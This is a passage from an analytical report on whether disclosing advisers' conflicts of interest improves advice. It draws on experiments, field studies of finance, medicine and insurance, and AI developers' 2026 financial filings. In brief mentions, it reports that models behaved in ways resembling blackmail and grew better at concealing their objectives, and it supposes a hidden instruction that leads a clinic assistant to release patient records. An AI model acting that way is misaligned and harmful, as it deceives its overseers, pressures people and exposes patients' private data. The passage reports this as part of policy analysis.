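Warnings work better when people have something to compare the advice with. Robertson found that disclosure improved estimates when an unbiased adviser was also available, although participants were poor judges of when they needed one. Loewenstein and colleagues are more cautious. In one of the 2011 experiments, people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also had unconflicted advice, but apparently only under four conditions:

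- They knew which advice was unbiased.
- They knew which adviser had a conflict.
- The conflicted advice was clearly biased.
- Both pieces of advice arrived together.

The clinic-software firm could come close to this by reading the system card alongside an independent evaluation, if both stated who paid for them. It would still have trouble meeting the third condition, because a subtle omission is much harder to notice than an inflated price.

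### Pressure to follow advice that people distrust

Disclosure can also make it harder to turn an adviser down. In the lottery experiments by Sah and colleagues, "choosers" picked between two die rolls, A and B, each with its own list of prizes. In a pilot test of the first pair of lists, 98% of people preferred die A. Advisers with a conflict of interest could win a prize only if the chooser picked die B. In the basic version, the adviser handed over a written recommendation and watched the chooser decide. Advisers who had to disclose their conflict also wrote that "it is in my interest that you choose die B".

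The table shows how many choosers took die B when their adviser recommended it.

| Experiment | Participants | Version | Followed the bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 240 | No disclosure | 53% |
| | | Adviser discloses | 81% |
| 2. Larger prizes | 124 | No disclosure | 36% |
| | | Adviser discloses | 82% |
| 3. Source of disclosure | 144 | Researchers disclose | 52% |
| | | Adviser discloses | 84% |
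| 4. Adviser's knowledge | 252 | Researchers disclose, adviser doesn't know | 47% |
| | | Researchers disclose, adviser knows | 72% |
| | | Adviser discloses | 92% |
| 5. Private decisions | 278 | No disclosure, chooser decides alone | 15% |
| | | Adviser discloses, chooser decides alone | 59% |
| | | No disclosure, chooser decides in public and can reconsider alone | 28%, then 28% |
| | | Adviser discloses, chooser decides in public and can reconsider alone | 88%, then 50% |
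| 6. Adviser knows more about one prize | 132 | No disclosure | 64% |
| | | Adviser discloses | 87% |

In the first five experiments, choosers could see every prize, so they did not rely on the adviser's knowledge. Those who heard about the adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it. They reported wanting to help the adviser and feeling uncomfortable about refusing. Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a beggar, whose request is hard to turn down face to face. Loewenstein and colleagues add that people worry a refusal will look like an accusation of dishonesty.

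The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from the researchers, when the adviser didn't know about it, or when the chooser could decide or reconsider alone. But even among people who decided alone, disclosure raised the share who followed bad advice from 15% to 59%. The third and fourth experiments had no group without disclosure, so they show that people do better when a third party discloses the conflict than when the adviser does, but not that they do better than with no disclosure.

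AI customers are likely to feel much less of this pressure. The clinic-software firm can read a developer's accounts and system card without a salesperson present, and few managers would choose a model that leaks data as a favour to a large company. The pressure is more plausible where a customer deals regularly with one salesperson. In that case, publishing margins in a company filing or a regulator's database would be safer than having the salesperson disclose them.

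### When disclosure improved advice

The experiments described so far gave advisers a conflict of interest they couldn't avoid. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) first repeated this arrangement and then let advisers refuse the conflict. Advisers saw a large grid of dots and knew exactly how many were filled in. Estimators saw only a small corner of the grid and earned $5 if they guessed the number of filled dots in the whole grid to within ten.

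When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure backfired again. Across 97 pairs, advisers overstated the number of dots by an average of 29 when their incentives stayed hidden and by 92 when they had to disclose them.

In the next two experiments, advisers could choose between earning $5 for an accurate estimate and $10 for one that was at least 100 dots too high. In the last experiment, some could also decide whether to disclose their choice.

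| Experiment | Disclosure | Advisers who accepted the conflict | Average overstatement in the advice | Estimators' average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 pairs | None | 63% | 62 dots | $0.71 |
| 101 pairs | Compulsory | 33% | 8 dots | $1.73 |
| 248 pairs | None | 39% | 57 dots | $1.49 |
| 248 pairs | Compulsory | 16% | 23 dots | $2.53 |
| 248 pairs | Voluntary | 24% | 32 dots | $2.59 |

Disclosure helped because fewer advisers accepted the conflict, but it did not restrain those who did. In the larger experiment, they overstated the number of dots by 144 without disclosure and by 146 with compulsory disclosure. Their estimators did not seem to benefit from knowing about the conflict, although this comparison includes only 14 pairs with compulsory disclosure. Most advisers who refused the conflict gave ethical reasons, and in the smaller experiment they earned less than those who accepted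 it.

An AI developer can't refuse to profit from its own models, so the version of the experiment with an unavoidable conflict fits its main incentive better. It can avoid some other incentives, for example by no longer paying managers who approve releases a bonus based on sales. If a rule made those bonuses public, a developer might prefer to report that it had none. This suggests that disclosure rules are more likely to help when they cover incentives the company could realistically give up.

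Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that in other studies with favourable results, disclosure reduced bias mainly where listeners could catch the adviser lying. In an experiment by Koch and Schmidt, for instance, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and feedback after each round exposed the many who gave figures outside it. The coin-jar advisers knew only a broad range, so even inflated advice could have been an honest mistake. Cain and Banker think the coin-jar situation is more realistic, because much bias in fields such as medicine is unintentional.

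Cain helped design the coin-jar experiment and so has an interest in defending it, but the distinction is useful for AI. A developer that reports a false score on a public test risks exposure, and disclosing its margin may encourage customers to check. Disclosure is less likely to deter a developer from understating the risk from hidden instructions, because a developer that calls the risk "low" can always say that this was its honest judgement.

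The form of the advice may also matter. Chung and Harbaugh (2018), in *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts*, studied a game in which an expert who benefits from either of two actions recommends one, and the listener can reject both. The clinic-software firm faces the same choice when a developer recommends one of its two models and the firm could buy from a rival instead. When listeners knew which action a biased expert favoured, they partly discounted a recommendation for it, but the recommendation still made them less likely to reject both actions. In Chung and Harbaugh's 2017 draft, biased experts lied even more when listeners were unsure about the bias.

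Transparency therefore made biased experts more honest in this game, whereas it made the coin-jar advisers exaggerate. One likely reason is that an expert who can only name one of two options cannot exaggerate to compensate when the listener becomes sceptical. But even experts known to be unbiased tended to recommend whatever the listener already favoured, so transparency did not guarantee good advice.

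### Reputation

Advisers who want repeat business have a reason to be accurate, but most of these experiments leave out that incentive. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) added customer ratings to the coin-jar experiment. Its 72 participants played 29 rounds as advisers or clients. Each client picked one of two advisers after seeing their star ratings, read that adviser's estimates for two jars, chose a jar and then rated the adviser. An adviser earned 75 cents for each client who picked them and another 50 cents if the client chose jar A.

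When clients didn't know about the bonus for jar A, advisers showed no bias towards it. When clients did know, advisers valued the same jar about 52 cents higher if it was jar A than if it was jar B. This distortion was small compared with the average jar's value of $17.77, but it was enough to change some choices. Clients rated these advisers about as highly as before. Given the same estimates, clients were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose jar A when they knew the adviser would gain from it.

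Deck and Tracy conclude that disclosure can do harm even when advisers care about their reputations. They also point out that reputation may have been unusually effective in the experiment, because advisers earned most of their money from being picked, and clients learned the exact value of their chosen jar and the approximate value of the other.

AI developers also depend on repeat business, but their customers get much poorer feedback. The clinic-software firm won't learn how many records a rival's model would have leaked, so it can't easily tell whether a developer deserves its reputation. Reputation is therefore a weaker safeguard even without disclosure, so disclosure can do less harm by undermining it.

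### Choosing whether to publish

AI developers often have to decide whether to withhold a test result, which is different from shading an estimate. The closest evidence in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments comes from advisers who could choose whether to reveal their incentives. All 65 who had refused the conflict of interest said so. Of the 20 who had accepted it, 11 disclosed it and nine stayed silent, so every silent adviser had a conflict. Estimators rated the trustworthiness of silent advisers at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for those who disclosed.

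This resembles unravelling, but few advisers seem to have reasoned that way. Only two of the 11 who admitted a conflict said they did it because the estimator would guess it anyway, while seven gave ethical reasons. The researchers also told estimators whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Many receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment trusted silence too much, and Sah and Loewenstein cite a similar mistake by filmgoers. Films that studios release without showing them to critics earn more than films with bad reviews, because some people don't suspect that the studio is hiding a poor film.

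A system card doesn't normally alert its reader to a missing result. A standard list of tests, with a blank beside any result the developer withheld, could serve the same purpose as the notice in Sah and Loewenstein's experiment. The clinic-software firm would then see that a score for resisting hidden instructions was missing, even if it hadn't thought to look for one.

Neither of these experiments let senders choose whether to publish a verifiable result while also varying whether receivers knew the sender's motive. Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego's experiment didn't either, because receivers always knew what the sender wanted. A direct test of Onuchic's model would give senders different profits on different products, let them publish or withhold true scores, and reveal those profits to only half of the receivers.

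## What happened when finance, medicine and advertising had to disclose incentives

Advisers in the laboratory experiments could change their advice or, at most, turn down a conflict of interest. Under a real disclosure rule, advisers can also recommend a different product, find another source of income or change jobs. Field studies can detect these responses. But regulators rarely introduce disclosure on its own, and they don't choose at random whom it covers, so it is harder to tell which changes disclosure caused.

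The table lists five rules, one of which researchers tested before it took effect.

| Rule | What it makes public | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| India, July 2010 | Agents' commissions on one type of life insurance | Visits to agents before and after the rule |
| United States, 2002 to 2005 | Banks' business with the companies their stock analysts rate | Analysts with and without such ties, before and after several reforms |
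| United States, proposed in 2002 | What lenders pay mortgage brokers | Recent borrowers who did or didn't see the notice |
| United States, since 2014 | Drug companies' payments to doctors | Payments and patients' attitudes over time |
| Germany, stricter labelling rules | Which Instagram posts are paid advertising | Influencers in Spain |

Three outcomes of these disclosure rules matter for AI: whether conflicts of interest shrank, whether customers made better choices, and whether advisers shared less information or moved to products the rules didn't cover.

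### Did the conflicts shrink?

Stock analysts at investment banks advise investors on which companies' shares to buy, while the banks earn fees from those companies for selling shares or arranging mergers. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes investigators' allegations that, around 2000, bankers evaluated analysts, influenced their pay, and implicitly promised favourable research to companies whose business they wanted.

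Regulators responded with disclosure rules and much else besides.

| Date | New disclosure | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2002 | Analysts must reveal conflicts in reports and public appearances | Bankers may not supervise analysts or approve their reports, and banks may not tie analysts' pay to particular deals |
| February 2003 | Analysts must certify that their views are their own and reveal any related pay | None |
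| April 2003 | Ten large banks, later twelve, must tell investors about conflicts and how past recommendations performed | The same banks pay more than $1.4 billion, separate research from banking, stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue and supply independent research |
| July 2003 | Analysts must reveal client relationships and other payments from the company | Analysts may not help pitch for banking business, and banks may not punish them for unfavourable research |
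| April 2005 | None | Analysts may not take part in presentations that market new shares |

The April 2003 changes came from a legal settlement called the Global Settlement, while the other reforms applied across the industry. Because the reforms combined disclosure with firewalls, pay rules and penalties, simply comparing recommendations before and after them can't isolate the effect of disclosure.

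GAO reviewed six studies of stock analysts' optimism, and five found fewer positive recommendations after the reforms, more negative ones, or both. One of the five, by Barber and colleagues, found that the ratio of "buy" to "sell" recommendations was 35 to 1 at one point and 3 to 1 by June 2003. The reforms may not have caused this change, because the share of "buy" recommendations began falling in mid-2000, almost two years before the first rule, when the stock market was also falling.

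In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) made a better comparison, between analysts whose employers had recently sold a company's shares to investors and other analysts. The affiliated analysts were more likely to recommend buying before September 2002, but not afterwards. They were still more reluctant than others to give a pessimistic rating, so part of the bias remained.

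The best evidence on which reforms mattered is a comparison of the twelve banks in the settlement with the rest of the industry. Larocque (2017), in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, summarises a study with Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller that covers 1998 to 2009. The extra optimism of affiliated analysts fell by as much as 81% at the twelve banks and had disappeared by the end of the period, but it remained strong at other banks. Analysts at both groups of banks had to disclose their conflicts, but only the twelve had paid penalties and accepted the settlement's stricter separation of research from banking.

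Disclosure and the milder industry-wide rules therefore seem to have done little by themselves. Larocque attributes the difference to the higher expected cost of publishing biased research at the twelve banks. These banks were also among the largest and had attracted the most attention from prosecutors, so they might have changed more than others under any rule. Still, the bias that persisted elsewhere suggests that disclosure was not enough to remove it. The study found more lasting bias than Kadan and colleagues did, perhaps because it also included ties from selling companies' debt and advising on mergers.

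Doctors can refuse payments from drug companies, so disclosure could reduce their conflicts of interest directly. Since 2014 a federal website, Open Payments, has listed payments to each doctor by name, including free meals and consulting fees. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, followed payments for 16 diabetes drugs to about 50,000 doctors over 29 months. They estimate that disclosure reduced monthly payments by an average of 2%, with smaller reductions for the doctors who had received the most. Companies knew in 2013 that publication was coming, so some may have cut their payments earlier. The effect still looks far smaller than in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, where compulsory disclosure roughly halved the share of advisers who accepted a conflict.

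*The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media* (Ershov and Mitchell, 2025) compared Instagram influencers in Germany, which had strengthened its disclosure rules, with those in Spain. German influencers labelled many more of their advertisements, but the amount of sponsored content also rose by 12%. The study used keywords and machine learning to infer whether unlabelled posts were sponsored, so the 12% figure depends on how well this method recognises hidden advertising. The comparison with Spain rules out the general growth of influencer marketing as an explanation, provided that the two markets would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

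Their 2021 version notes that economic theory doesn't predict the direction of such a rule's effect. A label might put followers off and make sponsorship less valuable. The rule might also reassure followers that unlabeled posts are sincere, which would make hidden advertisements more valuable.

### Did customers choose better?

The mortgage study gives the clearest evidence on how customers use information about an adviser's pay, because it was a controlled experiment. In 2002 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a notice about the "yield spread premium", which a lender pays a broker when the borrower accepts an interest rate above the lender's standard one. Economists at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tested the notice on more than 500 people who had recently taken out mortgages.

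In *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2004) report that a notice disclosing mortgage brokers' compensation was likely to confuse borrowers and lead a significant proportion of them to choose a more expensive loan than necessary. The notice also created a substantial bias against brokers' loans, even when they cost no more than a direct lender's. Two alternative versions had similar effects.

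Suppose, for example, that a broker and a direct lender offer the same interest rate, with fees of $3,000 from the broker and $3,500 from the lender. The broker's loan is $500 cheaper, but the broker also discloses a $2,000 payment from the lender funding the loan. A borrower who adds this payment to the fees will think the broker's loan costs $5,000 and choose the other one. The direct lender may be making just as much money from its loan, but it doesn't disclose this on its form.

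The FTC reported that its staff were concerned that the proposed rule covered brokers but not other mortgage providers. Borrowers in the experiment saw a payment on the broker's form and none on the other, so they had good reason to think less of the broker.

People in the coin-jar experiments made the opposite mistake and didn't discount biased advice enough. The difference probably comes from what other information people had. Those guessing the value of the coins were uncertain of it, so knowing the adviser's motive helped them judge how far to trust the suggestion. Borrowers could already see the cost of each loan on the form, and knowing the broker's pay didn't help them tell which loan was cheaper. Similarly, the clinic-software firm has good reason to consider a developer's margin when the developer merely asserts that a risk is low. If the firm has rerun a test itself, it learns little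 about the result from the margin, and a large margin might drive it away from the safer model.

The participants were real borrowers, but the loans they compared were hypothetical. The experiment also could not show how brokers would respond to the notice. Brokers might have cut their charges once borrowers could see them, which would have helped borrowers even if the notice confused them. Regulators later restricted the payments themselves, and since 2011 US rules have barred lenders from paying brokers more for arranging a higher interest rate.

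Disclosing stock analysts' conflicts of interest may have added little, because the market as a whole seems to have discounted biased advice already. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, found that share prices and trading volumes reflected these conflicts even during the stock-market bubble of the late 1990s. In the year after analysts revised a recommendation, the shares did no worse if the analyst had a larger conflict.

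But market prices mostly reflect what professional investors do. GAO cites a study by De Franco, Lu and Vasvari, who found that misleading recommendations at the banks in the settlement had transferred wealth from individual investors to institutions. Similar differences between the two groups remained after the reforms. Analysts at many banks now name a few shares as their "top picks", and *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* reports that the companies chosen are more likely to be clients of the analyst's bank. The picks are still more valuable to investors than ordinary "buy" recommendations, but individuals, unlike institutions, can't tell the good ones from the bad ones.

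A large company that tests several AI models before buying resembles the institutional investors. The clinic-software firm may be closer to the individual investor, although it has an engineer. A disclosure rule could therefore have no effect on the most experienced customers, who already discounted the developer's claims, and also fail to help the customers who didn't.

Most patients never saw the payment information about their doctors. Pham-Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Public Awareness of and Contact With Physicians Who Receive Industry Payments*, surveyed American adults in 2014, around the time Open Payments began publishing. About 65% had recently seen a doctor who received industry payments. Only 12% knew that payment information was publicly available, and 5% knew whether their own doctor had received any payments. Awareness may have grown since then, but patients still have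 to look up their doctor.

The website may still have changed how patients felt. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter et al., 2019) found that disclosure was associated with lower trust in people's own doctors, whether or not those doctors had taken payments. Knowing about the payments may help a patient who avoids a heavily paid doctor, but a patient who becomes suspicious of a doctor who took nothing gains no benefit and may ignore good advice.

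The Instagram studies measure likes and comments, which are even weaker evidence of the quality of decisions. *Regulatory Warnings and Endorsement Disclosures on Social Media* examined nearly 150,000 posts over six years, during which the FTC sent warning notices to some influencers. Influencers who received a notice disclosed more advertising afterwards and got fewer likes and comments. Other influencers within the FTC's reach also disclosed more than a comparison group.

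*Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024), which covers several countries, found that sponsored posts get less engagement on average but that labelling them properly doesn't reduce it further. Followers may recognise many advertisements without a label or dislike promotional posts for other reasons. A warning notice could also have led influencers to change what they posted. Neither study shows whether followers bought better products.

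### Did advisers share less or move outside the rule?

The clearest example of advisers avoiding a rule comes from India. From 1 July 2010, insurance agents there had to disclose their commission on unit-linked policies, which combine life insurance with investment in shares. They didn't have to disclose it on whole life policies, which combine insurance with a more conventional form of saving. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) found that agents responded by recommending other high-commission products that the rule didn't cover.

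Their evidence comes from trained auditors who visited agents while posing as customers. The 2013 version gives results for 149 visits before the rule and 108 after it. On each visit, the auditor first asked about unit-linked policies. Agents could recommend more than one product.

| Agent recommended | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A unit-linked policy | 83% | 56% |
| A whole life policy | 15% | 43% |
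| A term policy, which provides insurance only | 1% | 1% |

Recommendations for unit-linked policies dropped immediately, so a gradual change in fashion is an unlikely cause. But the study has no comparison group of agents unaffected by the rule, and the auditors happened to visit more agents of the state-owned insurer after the rule took effect. Agents of state-owned insurers recommended far fewer unit-linked policies throughout. When Anagol and colleagues adjusted for this, the meeting place and differences between auditors, the drop was 19 percentage points, and recommendations for whole life policies rose by 17 points. Among agents of private insurers, the drop was only 7 points and could have been due to chance.

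In about half of the visits, the auditor asked what commission they would be paying, but this made little difference. Recommendations for unit-linked policies fell from 85% to 54% when the auditor asked and from 81% to 55% when the auditor didn't. Agents seem to have avoided the product covered by the rule whether or not the customer showed interest in commissions.

Customers were already entitled to know the total charges on a unit-linked policy, including the commission. The July rule added only the agent's share of that total. The agents changed their recommendations even though the information about total charges stayed the same. The rule resembles one requiring an AI developer to publish its margin on a model whose price customers already know.

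The move to whole life insurance didn't improve the advice. In one example from the paper, a 35-year-old man pays 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years for a savings policy and collects 878,000 rupees when it ends. For the same money, he could buy a term policy with the same initial cover, put the rest into government savings certificates, and end up with 1,321,686 rupees, about 50% more. Anagol and colleagues don't show that whole life policies were worse than unit-linked ones, so the rule may not have harmed customers, but it didn't lead agents to recommend term insurance.

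Mentioning a competitor had more effect in a separate experiment in another city. Some auditors said they wanted affordable cover but had heard that whole life insurance might suit them. Agents included a term policy in their recommendation 9% of the time when auditors said they had heard this from a friend, and 19% of the time when they said they had heard it from another agent. Most of the agents who included term insurance recommended it alongside a whole life policy rather than in place of one, so the improvement was partial. The clinic-software firm might still get better advice by telling a developer that it is also testing a rival's model.

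Anagol and colleagues conclude that disclosure requirements should be consistent across substitute products. They acknowledge that their study is weaker evidence about a rule covering every insurance policy, since agents would then have had no policy exempt from disclosure to switch to.

Influencers could avoid the German rules by leaving out the label, without changing products. Rotman School of Management's *When ad transparency backfires*, a summary of Ershov and Mitchell's research, reports that undisclosed advertising increased along with total advertising. Followers who rely on labels could therefore see more hidden advertising than before. An AI developer would find it harder to evade a rule like this, because auditors check a large company's accounts but nobody checks most influencers' contracts.

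Kadan and colleagues found that stock analysts' recommendations became less informative to investors overall after the reforms. Analysts issued fewer optimistic recommendations, and these became more informative. They issued more neutral and pessimistic ones, which became less informative.

These findings are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose we measure how informative a recommendation is by how far it moves the share price. Before the reforms, 60 in every 100 recommendations are optimistic and move prices by 1%, while the other 40 move them by 4%. The average is 2.2%. After the reforms, 45 are optimistic and 55 are not, and both kinds move prices by 2%. The optimistic ones are now twice as informative, but the average has fallen to 2%. The others move prices less than before because a "sell" rating attracts less attention when analysts give it regularly than when they almost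 never do.

Many brokerages also switched to cruder ratings, replacing a five-level scale, such as "strong buy" to "strong sell", with three levels. If a brokerage merges "strong buy" with "buy" and "strong sell" with "sell", the new scale is less informative in Blackwell's sense, because investors could work out the new rating from the old one but not the old from the new. The 2002 rule requiring brokerages to publish the distribution of their recommendations used only "buy", "hold" and "sell", which may have encouraged the change. A standard form for AI safety results could similarly lead developers to report less detail if it offered only "low", "medium" and "high" as levels of risk.

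GAO's review suggests some caution in concluding that information was lost. Of the ten studies it examined, those that looked at whether recommendations had become more informative or more profitable for investors had mixed results. Two others found that analysts' recommendations had come to match their own earnings forecasts more closely, which suggests that analysts were more often saying what they believed. Even if recommendations did become less informative, the firewalls or the loss of banking revenue could be responsible. Banks had used that revenue to pay for research, and *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* reports that many of the most highly ranked analysts left the banks' research departments.

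Some of the bias moved to relationships that the reforms didn't cover. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who forecast the earnings of banks, including banks that might hire them. For these potential employers, an analyst's first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic, which flatters the bank, and the last was relatively pessimistic, which gives it an easy target to beat. This pattern became stronger after the settlement, and analysts who showed more of it were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

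Most of the reforms did not cover bond research, although the certification rule of February 2003 did. GAO found that bond analysts faced conflicts similar to those of stock analysts, and that regulators had little success persuading firms to follow voluntary principles. Open Payments also left out some prescribers at first. It covered payments to doctors, but companies did not have to record payments to nurse practitioners or physician assistants until 2021.

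### The closest match to an AI developer

The Indian insurance agents resemble an AI developer more closely than the other advisers do. Each agent worked for a single insurer and chose which of its products to recommend, knowing that some paid more than others. A developer also offers its own models and earns more on some than on others. If it had to publish its margins on models sold by the token but not on subscriptions, it could steer the clinic-software firm towards a ready-made health assistant at a flat monthly price. It could run more safety tests on the assistant and publish better-presented results, without making a false statement about either product.

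A developer could also make a product look less profitable by assigning it more of the costs that its products share. The agents could not do this, because a commission is a sum that somebody else pays, while a developer's margin depends on how it divides shared costs. For example, training one large model may help the developer build several smaller ones, and there is no single correct way to divide the training cost between them. A rule covering every product would prevent the kind of switching seen in India, but it would not settle how to divide shared costs.

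The agents differ from a developer in what they know. They didn't design the policies, and customers could in principle compare the policies using the insurers' sales documents. A follow-up survey in the 2017 paper suggests that agents' limited knowledge explains part of their poor advice. A developer, by contrast, runs its own tests, so it can withhold evidence as well as choose what to recommend. None of these field studies measured whether advisers with verifiable evidence withheld more of it once their incentives were public.

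Most advisers in these fields were selling or judging another company's product, so their conflicts were easier to remove than an AI developer's. A doctor can refuse a drug company's money and go on treating patients. A lender can pay a broker the same amount whatever the interest rate, and a bank can stop paying analysts out of its banking revenue. An AI developer can't stop profiting from its own models. Its closest counterpart in the mortgage market is the direct lender, which sells its own loans and wasn't covered by the proposed notice.

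An analyst is like an outside evaluator that reviews a model while hoping for more work from its developer. Disclosure alone appears to have done little about that kind of conflict at the banks outside the settlement.

The reforms at the twelve banks suggest that a developer could stop sales managers from deciding which safety results to publish and from influencing the pay of the staff who run the tests. The company would still profit from good results, but the people reporting them would have less to gain personally. The banks accepted similar restrictions under court orders, and independent monitors checked that they complied. The banks have since asked to be released from the remaining restrictions, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission consented in December 2025, subject to court approval, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). An industry-wide rule from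 2015 now covers conflicts between research and banking.

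## What AI developers have published about their money and their safety findings

An AI developer's accounts show its commercial incentives, but several leading companies kept theirs private until 2026. Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share offering. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had reported that their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Researchers can now check whether companies that reveal more about their money also reveal more about their safety findings.

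### What Anthropic told investors

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, and had a net loss of $80.7 billion. Of that loss, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes that investors can exchange for shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and points to a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. Anthropic still lost $8.3 billion without the accounting charge, so whether it was profitable depends on the measure. The October filing left out the third quarter, for which Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg report of an 11% adjusted operating margin.

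That margin is an average across everything Anthropic sells. If half its revenue came from large models and half from small ones, the average would be 11% whether both earned 11%, the large models earned 40% and the small ones lost 18%, or the other way round. Published accounts of the filing give no profit figure for any single model, and American accounting rules don't require one. They require profit by business segment, but only revenue by type of product. The clinic-software firm therefore can't tell these cases apart, and Anthropic's motives are still hidden in Onuchic's sense.

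Even a margin for each model might mislead. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion and reports that some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. For example, if Anthropic has paid for enough computing power to answer 100 million messages a month and customers send 80 million, answering another million costs it almost nothing extra, so it keeps nearly the whole fee. If customers already use all of that capacity, it has to buy more or turn someone away. Anthropic's gain from one more sale therefore depends on how much of its capacity is in use, which customers can't see and which may change from month to month.

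Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows who controls the company. Its cover pages describe five classes of shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary investors | One vote per share |
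| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of some directors |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake | Elects and can remove a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few matters only |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost none |

Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic while they stay, and that together with employees they can overrule the trust. Outside shareholders who wanted faster sales could not force this by voting, but they could sell their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might value the company less because of its public duties.

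A customer reading a system card would find it more useful to know how Anthropic pays the people who decide what goes into the card. A prospectus has to report the pay of top executives, but not of the managers below them.

### Safety as an asset and a liability

Anthropic has a commercial interest in a reputation for safety. On the cover of its prospectus, it presents its legal form as consistent with a "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". In *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Lansing (2026) argues that openness about danger is good publicity because it makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public. Lansing also quotes Anthropic telling investors that any safety controversy or incident, "whether actual or perceived", could seriously damage its business.

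Anthropic's principles can also lose it customers. It refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a security risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic thinks the dispute might lead some customers to delay or cancel purchases.

Two other warnings concern disclosure itself. Lansing quotes a passage in which Anthropic says regulators have used its disclosures to scrutinise it more closely than "less transparent competitors". *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Such drawbacks of disclosure can prevent unravelling, and they would exist even if every customer knew Anthropic's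 margins.

It is unclear how much these warnings influenced anyone at Anthropic. Investors may sue a company that leaves a real danger out of its prospectus, and listing a remote one does the company little harm, so lawyers tend to include everything. This helps to explain why Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, a length that can make the important facts hard to find. The next longest in Mills's comparison of technology companies has 50,400, and Meta's had 15,600.

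Readers disagree about how candid Anthropic's filing is. Its risk factors include catastrophic risks to humanity and models that have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and Mills calls them the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays the danger down "quite a lot". They disagree partly because they compare the filing with different things. Other prospectuses don't mention human extinction. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan notes, whereas the filing attributes the concern to unnamed people inside and outside the company.

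Anthropic acknowledges that profit and safety can conflict. Mills reports the company's statement that its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than it can develop and check safety measures. Nolan adds a warning that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline". A developer whose ability to measure this declines could publish every result and still leave customers less well informed than before.

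Mowshowitz also read the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow development unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next training run. Investors who relied on that reading would have wrongly predicted the company's behaviour, even though lawyers had checked every sentence of the filing.

Chakravorti objects that the filing counts only what AI might cost shareholders. If a hidden instruction made the clinics' assistant release a patient's records, the harm would count in the prospectus as a lawsuit or a cancelled contract. Chakravorti compared the risk section with a register of 103 AI risks and found that the section mentions over-reliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti created the register and wants companies to file a second document based on this kind of accounting, but the gap exists because a prospectus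 is meant to protect people who buy shares.

### What other developers tell investors

Companies that have reported to investors for many years don't reveal profit by model either.

| Company | How it reports its AI business |
|---|---|
| Google | Its parent, Alphabet, reports profit for Google Services, Google Cloud and a group of smaller ventures. Services and Cloud both sell products that use its models, but Alphabet puts the cost of developing its general AI models in a shared corporate line |
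| Meta | Reports profit for its apps and for its virtual-reality division. The apps include its AI assistant and earn nearly all their money from advertising |
| SpaceX | Owns xAI and sold shares to the public in June 2026. Its investors are also buying a rocket and satellite-internet business |
| OpenAI | Had filed a draft prospectus in confidence by June, but had not published it by late October |

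The dates for SpaceX and OpenAI come from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, who expected OpenAI to list in 2027. In June, Axios thought OpenAI's prospectus would probably be public by the time Anthropic set its share price, so that investors could compare the two companies. Instead, investors had Anthropic's full accounts but only those OpenAI figures that the company chose to release or somebody leaked.

Meta can afford to give a model away if it draws people to its apps, and Google can sell one cheaply to win a cloud contract. Customers can see from the companies' annual reports that such motives are possible, but not how strong they are for any one model.

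### Two indices of openness

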